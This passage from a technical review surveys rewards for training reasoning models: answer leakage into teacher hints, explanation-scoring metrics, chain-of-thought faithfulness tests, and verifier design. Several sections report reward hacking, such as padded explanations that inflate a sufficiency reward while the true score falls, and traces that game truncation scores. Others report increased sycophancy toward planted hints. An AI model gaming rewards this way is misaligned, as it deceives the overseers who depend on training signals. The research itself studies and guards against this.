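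Another source of improvement is the teacher's reasoning mode. Qwen3 models can either think at length or answer directly, and some experiments pair a thinking teacher with a student that answers directly. Zhang and colleagues used this pairing with Qwen3-1.7B and included a teacher that saw no reference at all. After 100 steps, they measured the student's accuracy with thinking switched on:

| Teacher's reference | Change from the untrained model, in points |
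|---|---|
| None | +1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | +1.67 |
| Correct answer | +2.41 |
| Polished solution | +3.10 |
| Full reasoning trace | +2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain appeared without a reference. The researchers suggest that a teacher in thinking mode helps the student use abilities it already has, because the two modes share weights. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in three Qwen3 models, whose average score rose from 53.5 to 56.2 percent with a full solution and to 55.4 percent without one.

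The reference still matters somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a problem's genuine solution with an equally long solution to another problem, accuracy fell by about two points, though this was a single run. The drop is close to the 1.6-point gap in Li and colleagues' short-trace experiments. With SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, the version given the full trace scored two points higher after 50 steps than the version given no reference, but by step 100 every version had fallen below the untrained model.

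### Showing the teacher less

Robert and Qader rank the information a trainer can show the teacher by how directly it presupposes the solution. The bare final answer is riskiest, because the student cannot reconstruct it at test time and the teacher has nothing left to work out. A worked solution presupposes the answer just as fully but supplies the reasoning. They place a full reasoning trace below it, followed by a plan of the steps, criteria for a good answer, and feedback on errors. They caution that the literature only partly supports this order.

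One comparison cited in the review fits this well. On C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark, students scored 59.5 percent when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra and 71.3 when it saw hints for each step. But the teacher there was a stronger model than the student. In self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student, another study in the review found that showing the teacher only the final answer left the student's performance roughly unchanged.

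*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested hints that leave out the answer. A large model read each solution and wrote the name of a suitable method, a method-neutral description of the problem, and the problem's category. The table gives the average of each student's best scores on three mathematics competitions.

| Teacher's context | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
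|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Method name | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Neutral description | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.6 at 8 billion, but the full solution did better for the smallest model. The competitions have 90 problems in total, so 1.4 points is little more than one problem. In repeated runs, the neutral description and the category kept an average advantage in both larger models. Surprisingly, the category helps even though it gives almost no information about how to solve a particular problem.

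In the two larger models, the bare answer came within 0.2 points of the full solution, which is inconsistent with ranking it as the riskiest choice. Tian and colleagues also paired a thinking teacher with a student that answers directly, whereas Li and colleagues used the same mode for both. The gain from the teacher's thinking may therefore have hidden the harm from seeing the answer.

Hints meant to leave out the answer can still reveal it. A text search found no answers in the hints, but a model-assisted audit of 1,200 problems found information equivalent to the answer in 1.4 percent of the method names and 0.3 percent of the neutral descriptions. When the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the hints, the rates were 4.2 and 2.6 percent.

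Other repairs keep part of the solution. In AR-OPD, one of the methods in Robert and Qader's review, one teacher sees the first half of a trace without the answer and another sees everything. The student's target is

$$q = p_{\text{half}} + 0.6\,(p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{half}}).$$

If the two teachers assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 to a token, the target is 0.6. This reduced the method's count of shortcuts by more than 20 percent. A second method, ATESD, adjusts how much of the solution the teacher sees based on the student's progress, and gained 0.95 to 2.33 points.

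The largest improvement in the review came from a critique that copies the student's correct steps word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones. It beat the full solution by 5.27 points. A full solution changes the teacher's predictions even at tokens the student got right, while the critique concentrates the signal on the errors. Purified OPSD estimates the shortcut by showing a teacher the answer without the problem, then removes that teacher's influence from the signal. A student trained this way kept its expressions of uncertainty.

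### Combining the likelihood reward with token scores

*GeneralThinker* uses the log-likelihood reward to judge the whole response and an informed comparison only to divide the credit among its tokens. The score of a token is

$$s_t = \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x^+, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}),$$

where $x^+$ is the question with the reference answer added, $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. Because the two terms come from different models, the score mixes the effect of the answer with the effect of training so far:

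$$s_t = \big[\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x^+, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})\big] + \big[\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})\big].$$

The second bracket is zero at the start of training. Later it is positive for any token that training has made more likely, so these tokens can receive extra credit whether or not they are useful.

The method limits the damage this can do. It standardizes the scores within each trace, clips extreme values and rescales the result to a weight $w_t$ between −1 and 1. The token's advantage is then

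$$A_t = A + 0.1\,|A|\,w_t,$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response. If $A$ is 0.64, every token's advantage lies between 0.58 and 0.70. A misleading token score can shift credit within a trace but can never turn a penalty into a reward. The limits do nothing about a leak that has already raised the likelihood reward itself.

The ablations used Qwen2.5-1.5B and report average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks and four general ones.

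| Training | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood reward only | 31.49 | 36.37 |
| + token scores, no limits | 31.93 | 34.31 |
| + token scores, clipped | 32.98 | 34.53 |
| + token scores that cannot reverse the sign | 32.28 | 35.07 |
| + token scores with both limits | 33.97 | 37.04 |

Without limits, the token scores lowered general accuracy by two points and made training unstable, even though they reversed the sign of the advantage for only about 1 percent of tokens. With both limits, they beat the likelihood reward by 2.48 and 0.67 points. More than half of the 2.48-point gain comes from four additional questions solved in a 40-question competition.

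The smaller gain is also doubtful because general accuracy fell to 34.51 percent when the researchers halved the strength from 0.1 to 0.05. Accuracy was 36.37 percent at zero and 37.04 percent at 0.1, so a strength between them would be expected to give a similar result. Either the results vary by about two points from run to run or the method is oddly sensitive to this setting. *GeneralThinker* acknowledges that the token scores may still follow wording, formatting or hints of the answer.

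### A helper that rewrites the question

In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model, the refiner, learns to rewrite questions so that other, frozen models can solve them more easily. The refiner earns 1 point when a solver's answer is correct. It is given only the question, but it can solve the problem itself and include the result in the rewritten question. Training also makes six passes over the same 2,048 questions, so the refiner could learn their answers.

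To discourage this, Zhou and colleagues subtract a point if the new question $x'$ makes the reference answer much more predictable than the original question $x$ did. A separate judge model computes the perplexities, and the penalty applies when

$$\frac{\text{PPL}(a^* \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(a^* \mid x')} > 5.$$

The logarithm of this ratio is the likelihood gain per token of the reference answer, so the penalty applies to gains above $\log 5 = 1.61$ per token. The refiner therefore loses a point for the kind of increase that a likelihood reward encourages.

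The test catches disguised leaks well. For a problem whose answer is 7, a rewrite stating that the answer equals $2^3 - 1$ had a ratio of 17.5. But the test cannot catch leaks on easy questions. If the judge gives the answer a probability of 0.20 before the rewrite, as in the 17 × 6 example, the ratio cannot exceed 5, even if the rewrite makes the answer certain. For "What is 1 + 1?", the original perplexity was 1.26, so the ratio could not exceed 1.26.

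Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly early in training and then declined. In the final comparison, leaving it out lowered accuracy by between 0.6 and 2.2 points across three solvers and two benchmarks. Average accuracy changed by less than a point for thresholds from 2 to 7.

A legitimate clarification can also trigger the penalty. Suppose a question omits the unit, the answer in centimeters is 300, and the judge assigns "300" a probability of 0.1. Adding "in centimeters" might raise the probability to 0.6 without revealing anything about the solution. If the answer is a single token, the ratio is then 6. In a test on legitimate rewrites and rewrites with planted leaks, a threshold of 4 caught 87 percent of the leaks, and about one in thirty of the flagged rewrites was legitimate.

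Some useful rewrites clarify a question but also solve part of it. One of the refiner's examples asks for the sum of all multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. The new version asks for the sum of an arithmetic series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. It does not state the answer, 4,950, but it gives the first and last terms, which the solver would otherwise have to find. This is a good rewrite if the goal is to help a solver, but success on it is weaker evidence that the solver could have answered the original question.

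## How can an earned gain be told from a spurious one?

Researchers faced this problem around 2020, before anyone trained reasoning models with likelihood rewards, while looking for ways to score written explanations of a model's answers. One natural score is how much an explanation helps a reader guess the answer, but no explanation can score higher than one that simply states the answer.

### Explanations that give the answer away

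*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much more often a small language model guessed another model's answer when it saw an explanation as well as the question. An explanation counted as leaking if the small model could guess the answer from the explanation alone. The paper averaged the gains separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then took the mean of the two averages. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the small model's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 lower it by 5. The ordinary average is 8.5 points, but the adjusted score is 2.5.

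The adjustment becomes unreliable when few explanations are free of leaks. The small model classified about 85 percent of human explanations as leaking in a set of commonsense questions and 97 percent in a set of sentence pairs, so half of the score for the second set depends on 3 percent of the examples. The small model also misses some leaks, since the researchers could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations it classified as non-leaking. Human ratings do not solve the problem, because the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation gave the answer away.

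The same paper contains an early likelihood reward with a penalty for leaks. For the question $x$, the explanation $e$ and the model's own answer $\hat y$, the reward is

$$r = \alpha\,p(\hat y \mid x, e) - (1-\alpha)\,p(\hat y \mid e).$$

The second term penalizes explanations that reveal the answer without the question. Reinforcement learning with this reward was unstable. A gradient-based version of the same objective cut leakage in one case from 85.6 to 75.2 percent, but only one of its four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant. The penalty term also penalizes good reasoning, because "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so 102" reveals the answer as fully as "The answer is 102" does.

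Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compared each explanation with a vacuous one that only restates the question and answer as a sentence. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous explanation $b$ is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained one model $g$ to predict the answer $y$ from the explanation together with $b$, and another model $g'$ to predict it from $b$ alone. The score is

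$$\text{REV}(e) = \log g(y \mid e, b) - \log g'(y \mid b).$$

The subtracted term is the same for all explanations of the same answer, so it cannot change their order. REV can change the order only because $g$ also takes $b$ as input, and an explanation that repeats the answer adds nothing new to that input.

On a set of commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters did, while the leakage-adjusted score did not. But REV gives high scores to explanations that support wrong answers. Explanations from two large models averaged 0.92 and 0.99, although the first model answered 77 percent of the questions correctly and the second only 59 percent. A likelihood reward avoids this problem because it always scores the correct answer.

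A more basic weakness is that $b$ already contains the answer. If $g'$ learns to extract the answer from $b$, its prediction is nearly perfect and an explanation can hardly improve it. *RORA* (Jiang et al.) raises this objection and proposes a different correction.

### Training an evaluator to ignore leaks

RORA and REV both use *conditional V-information*, which measures how much a text helps a particular class of models predict something, beyond what they can already predict from the context. The V stands for the class of models, such as all the versions of a small network that training could produce. For an explanation $R$, an answer $Y$ and a question $X$, it is

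$$I_V(R \to Y \mid X) = H_V(Y \mid X) - H_V(Y \mid R, X),$$

where $H_V$ is the lowest average of $-\log p(Y)$ that any model in the class can achieve with the given input. The definition depends on the reader's abilities. An encrypted solution contains all the information about the answer, but it is worth nothing to a model that cannot decrypt it. In the terms used for likelihood rewards, conditional V-information is the average likelihood gain under scorers trained for the purpose.

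Restating the answer raises this quantity too, so RORA tries to make the evaluator ignore the restatement.

1. It trains a very simple classifier to predict the answer from the explanation alone, then measures how much each word contributes to the predictions across the whole data set. The classifier is too weak to learn reasoning, so the words it relies on are probably shortcuts.
2. A second model rewrites the flagged words as if the answer were "True", and again as if it were "False". The correct label stays the same, so "The answer is True" now appears with both labels and no longer predicts either.
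3. RORA trains the evaluator on all the versions together. A penalty discourages it from relying on patterns that hold in only one version.

The RORA score is the evaluator's average log-probability for the correct answer, minus that of a model that sees only the question.

The table compares these scores with the plain gain on StrategyQA, the set of true-or-false questions. Different methods score on different scales, so comparisons are useful only within each row.

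| Method | Relevant facts | Facts and answer | Question and answer restated | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gain | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| Leakage-adjusted score | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA, small evaluator | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA, stronger evaluator | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

Only RORA scores the facts clearly higher than the leaks and about the same with and without the answer attached. The leakage-adjusted score is undefined in two columns because every explanation there leaks. The same facts score over three times as high with the stronger evaluator, so a low score can also mean that the evaluator is too weak to use an explanation.

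Jiang and colleagues also scored explanations written by four language models. RORA ranked the models in the same order as human raters, but so did the plain gain. Scores for individual explanations are a better test. RORA's had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments, compared with 0.05 for REV's, but 0.36 is still weak for deciding which of eight traces to reinforce.

RORA also does not check whether an explanation is true. If the penalty in the third step is too strong, the evaluator unlearns useful features too, and all scores fall towards zero. On multiple-choice questions, explanations that only restated the question and answer still scored 0.325, a quarter of the score of human explanations.

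RORA finds leaks by averaging over the data set, which works when the same words, such as "True", repeatedly give the answer away. It works less well for arithmetic, where "102" is a leak for one question and an ordinary number in the next. A policy in training can also adopt wording that the classifier has never seen. RORA was designed to evaluate a fixed collection of explanations, so using it as a training reward would probably mean repeating all three steps as the policy changes.

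Masking the flagged words would be simpler, but Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that evaluators learn to use the masks as clues. For example, a mask before a main verb in an odd tense probably hides a "not".

Song and colleagues remove spurious cues inside a learned step scorer. They look for internal features that are more active on wrong steps that receive high scores, then average the score over versions with and without those features.

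### Changing the trace and observing the answer

Another approach is to alter a trace and see whether the model's answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several such tests, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. The researchers cut traces short, reworded them, replaced them with strings of dots, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

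The trace changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots did not raise accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning does not come merely from the extra computation of more tokens. Reworded traces worked about as well as the originals, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on exact phrasing either.

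A trace can change answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting the trace short changed the answers more than on any other task except algebra. Tests that shorten or remove the trace also cannot identify leaks, because removing a trace that consists of "The answer is 102" changes the answer, so the trace counts as important.

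Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, therefore combine a truncation test with a test of whether another reader can follow the trace. The truncation test, *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR), cuts the trace after each token $k$ and records the probability $p_k$ that the model gives its own final answer. With $p_T$ the probability after the full trace of $T$ tokens, the score is

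$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, each distribution has two outcomes: the model gives that answer or it doesn't. CIR is near zero if the model's answer is fixed from the start.

*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) deletes the answer string from the trace and asks a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if both answers agree and 0 otherwise. This rewards traces that a reader can follow without the question, which Hase and colleagues' leak penalty discourages. Unlike that penalty, SR first removes the stated answer, but it removes only exact matches, so indirect leaks would remain.

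The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with a 0/1 reward on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason did 18 points better. Both scores reliably improved only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points.

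These experiments used no likelihood reward, but the exact-match identity suggests that the result extends to the plain probability.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise CIR and SR. On eight tasks where both scores were near zero, they fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. SR then ended at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1, and CIR at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both scores and kept accuracy about the same. A policy could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so they also measured a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question, and it rose too.

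### When the test becomes the reward

A later study, *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that rewarding a model for how its trace does on these tests can make its reasoning worse. The study trained Gemma-3-4B on one logic task and one number puzzle, then tested it on five unseen tasks. Every version received a 0/1 reward for correct answers, and most also received a reward based on a test of the trace. In the table, "informative steps" are those that a judge model considered useful. "Hints acknowledged" is the share of cases in which a planted hint changed the answer and the model acknowledged this in its trace.

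| Additional reward | Accuracy on unseen tasks (%) | Trace length (tokens) | Informative steps (%) | Hints acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 1,890 | 52 | 18.8 |
| Truncation (early answering) | 34.2 | 350 | 41 | 4.8 |
| Truncation (CIR) | 34.2 | 316 | 31 | 10.7 |
| Scrambling (CRoS) | 46.8 | 1,762 | 54 | 34.0 |

Training with either truncation reward lowered the model's accuracy on unseen tasks below its initial 37.0 percent. Only about 30 percent of the resulting traces explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74 percent of those produced after training with the scrambling reward.

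The CIR formula shows how this can happen. In the earlier derivation of 17 × 6, the three steps raised the probability of 102 to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95. If the steps are equally long and the program cuts the trace only at the end of each step, CIR is 0.12. A trace with two empty sentences followed by "The answer is 102", with probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.93, has a CIR of 0.21. The empty trace scores higher because its probability doesn't rise until the last sentence, whereas the derivation loses credit for raising the probability earlier.

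Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found no such harm from CIR, perhaps because they tested the model on the tasks it was trained on. In the *CRoS* experiments, the CIR reward lowered scores by only 2 points on training tasks but by 7.6 points on unseen tasks.

Rewarding a trace when an inserted mistake changes the answer has a different side effect. A model that checks its work will notice the mistake and recover, which lowers its reward. After such training, 12 percent of traces contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18 percent under the 0/1 reward alone. On a puzzle that requires trying out calculations, 31 percent of steps contained a calculation, instead of 80 percent. Accuracy on the unseen tasks was still 43.0 percent, slightly higher than under the 0/1 reward.

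### Scrambling the steps

*CRoS* changes the order of the steps but not their content. It treats each line of the trace $z$ as a step and makes two shuffled versions, $\tilde z_1$ and $\tilde z_2$, that differ clearly from the original order. A frozen copy of the starting model then scores the response's own answer $a$:

$$F(z) = \ell(a \mid x, z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(a \mid x, \tilde z_1) + \ell(a \mid x, \tilde z_2)\big],$$

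where $\ell$ is the mean log-probability per token. Only correct responses receive this reward, and they receive it according to their rank within the group. Since their answers match the reference answer, this is in effect a likelihood reward with a scrambled trace as its baseline. IG-Search's comparison with random pages follows a similar idea, but scrambling keeps the same words on both sides, so the effects of vocabulary, length and a stated answer should largely cancel.

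The gain on unseen tasks over the 0/1 reward is 5 points, or 25 of 500 problems. Averaged over different numbers of attempts, 43.4 percent of problems also had at least one response that a judge model rated correct in both reasoning and answer, compared with 41.4 percent for the 0/1 reward. On the training tasks, scrambling gave no advantage at the default difficulty.

To show that the scrambling score is less sensitive to leaks, Yu and colleagues inserted a sentence revealing the answer at different points in the trace. The early-answering score varied between 0.25 and 0.68, the mistake-insertion score between 0.36 and 0.54, and the scrambling score only between 0.07 and 0.12. But the scores have different scales, and the scrambling score varied proportionally more than the mistake-insertion score, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 1.5.

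The effect of a stated answer also may not cancel completely, because its position matters, as Liu's experiments with small models showed. If scrambling moves "so the answer is 102" to the middle and leaves "7 × 6 = 42" at the end, the probability of 102 could fall even if the order of the argument didn't matter. A sound argument whose steps can come in any order, such as a list of separate cases, earns little reward. These are inferences from how the reward works, and the paper does not test them.

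The trained model also became more sycophantic. Its score for giving in to planted hints was 0.218, compared with 0.139 after training with the 0/1 reward and 0.106 before training. It also declined to answer unanswerable questions less often. The researchers suggest that a model that relies more on its trace is more likely to adopt whatever the trace contains. A trace can therefore have more influence on the answer without containing better reasoning.

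### Comparing the reward with an exact true score

All these tests estimate the quality of the reasoning indirectly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting where a program can compute that quality exactly. The model explains why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request. There are 124,416 possible requests, each with ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. For each decision, the program can list every minimal set of features that determines it. An explanation's true score is high if it cites the features that matter and no others.

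The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on various flawed rewards while the program computed the true score of every response. One flawed reward measured *sufficiency*, which is whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cites all ten features always passes. Another measured *recall*, the share of the decisive features that the explanation cites, and likewise did not penalize citing unnecessary features.

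Before training, they estimated each reward's *selection error*, the share of pairs in which the reward prefers the worse text, counting each tie as half. They used texts written for the purpose, some of them deliberately padded or incomplete. The true score started at 0.731. Where the table has two values, these come from two training runs.

| Training reward | Selection error | True score after training | Features cited, start to end |
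|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall | 0.132 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors in the cited features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |

Under the sufficiency reward, the model learned to pad its explanations. On new policies, the reward reached 0.940 in the first run while the true score fell to 0.667. Without the exact program, this run would have looked like a success. The reward for the decision alone failed because nearly every response already named the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal.

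The damage depended on the direction of the selection error as well as its size. For the same amount of misranking that reached the policy, rewards that overestimated quality did 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that underestimated it. The researchers explain that an overestimate gives the policy something to exploit, while an underestimate mostly wastes signal. In a second implementation, the sufficiency reward did damage in all ten runs, but the loss was 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. The researchers could not explain the difference.

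None of these rewards is a likelihood, so the experiment does not show how a likelihood reward would behave. But the design would suit a likelihood reward, because the program computes the true score independently of the training reward. Researchers could write a reference explanation that names the decisive features, train the model with the likelihood of that explanation as the reward, and record both the reward and the true score for every response. The decision alone would be a poor reference because it is too easy.

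The test before training would also apply to a likelihood reward. Selection error is closely related to ROC-AUC, which RLPR measured only on ordinary responses. The probe texts could include tricks that a model might learn during training, such as bare answers, wrong content that reuses phrases from the reference, and padding.

### Practical checks

A trainer without an exact program can still change one thing in a trace at a time and score it again. The derivation of 17 × 6 raised the probability of 102 from 0.20 to 0.95, a gain of 1.56. Removing its last step, which states the answer, lowers the probability to 0.60 and the gain to 1.10. That 1.10 does not depend on stating the answer, though it could come from other cues. By contrast, the trace "The answer is 102" loses its whole gain when the answer is removed.

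The *CRoS* results are a reason to run such checks on samples during training but keep them out of the reward. The table marks which checks have published results, but most of those results come from related measurements, not from policies trained on a likelihood reward.

| Check | What it isolates | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace: score the reference answer with the trace removed or replaced by "..." | How predictable the answer is from the question alone | Every cue inside the trace | Published: RLPR subtracts this score; Lanham and colleagues tested dots, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) and *CASE* (2026) still use the test |
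| Swapped wrong answer: change the answer stated in the trace and keep the steps | How much the scorer relies on the statement instead of the steps | Whether the steps are sound; a scorer that copies the last number fails good derivations too | Published for generated answers (Liu); its use on likelihood rewards is an inference |
| Answer string masked: hide every exact mention | The effect of stating the answer outright | Indirect leaks such as "six more than 96"; also removes a legitimate conclusion | Published: Welch and colleagues masked answers, and Yu and colleagues delete them before testing sufficiency |
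| Paraphrased reference: score the same answer in other words | Credit for sharing the reference's wording | Leaks of the answer's meaning; unnatural paraphrases lower every score | Published for average probabilities after training (Huang and colleagues); its use on single traces is an inference |
| Reformatted trace: reword it or change its layout, and keep the content | Credit for phrasing, layout and length | A stated answer, which survives rewording | Published for accuracy (Lanham and colleagues); its use on likelihood rewards is an inference |
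| Different scorer: score the trace with a model from another family | Quirks of one scorer that the policy has learned to exploit | Cues that work on most models, such as a plain statement of the answer | Inference, from Liu's finding that model families differ in how readily they copy a stated number |
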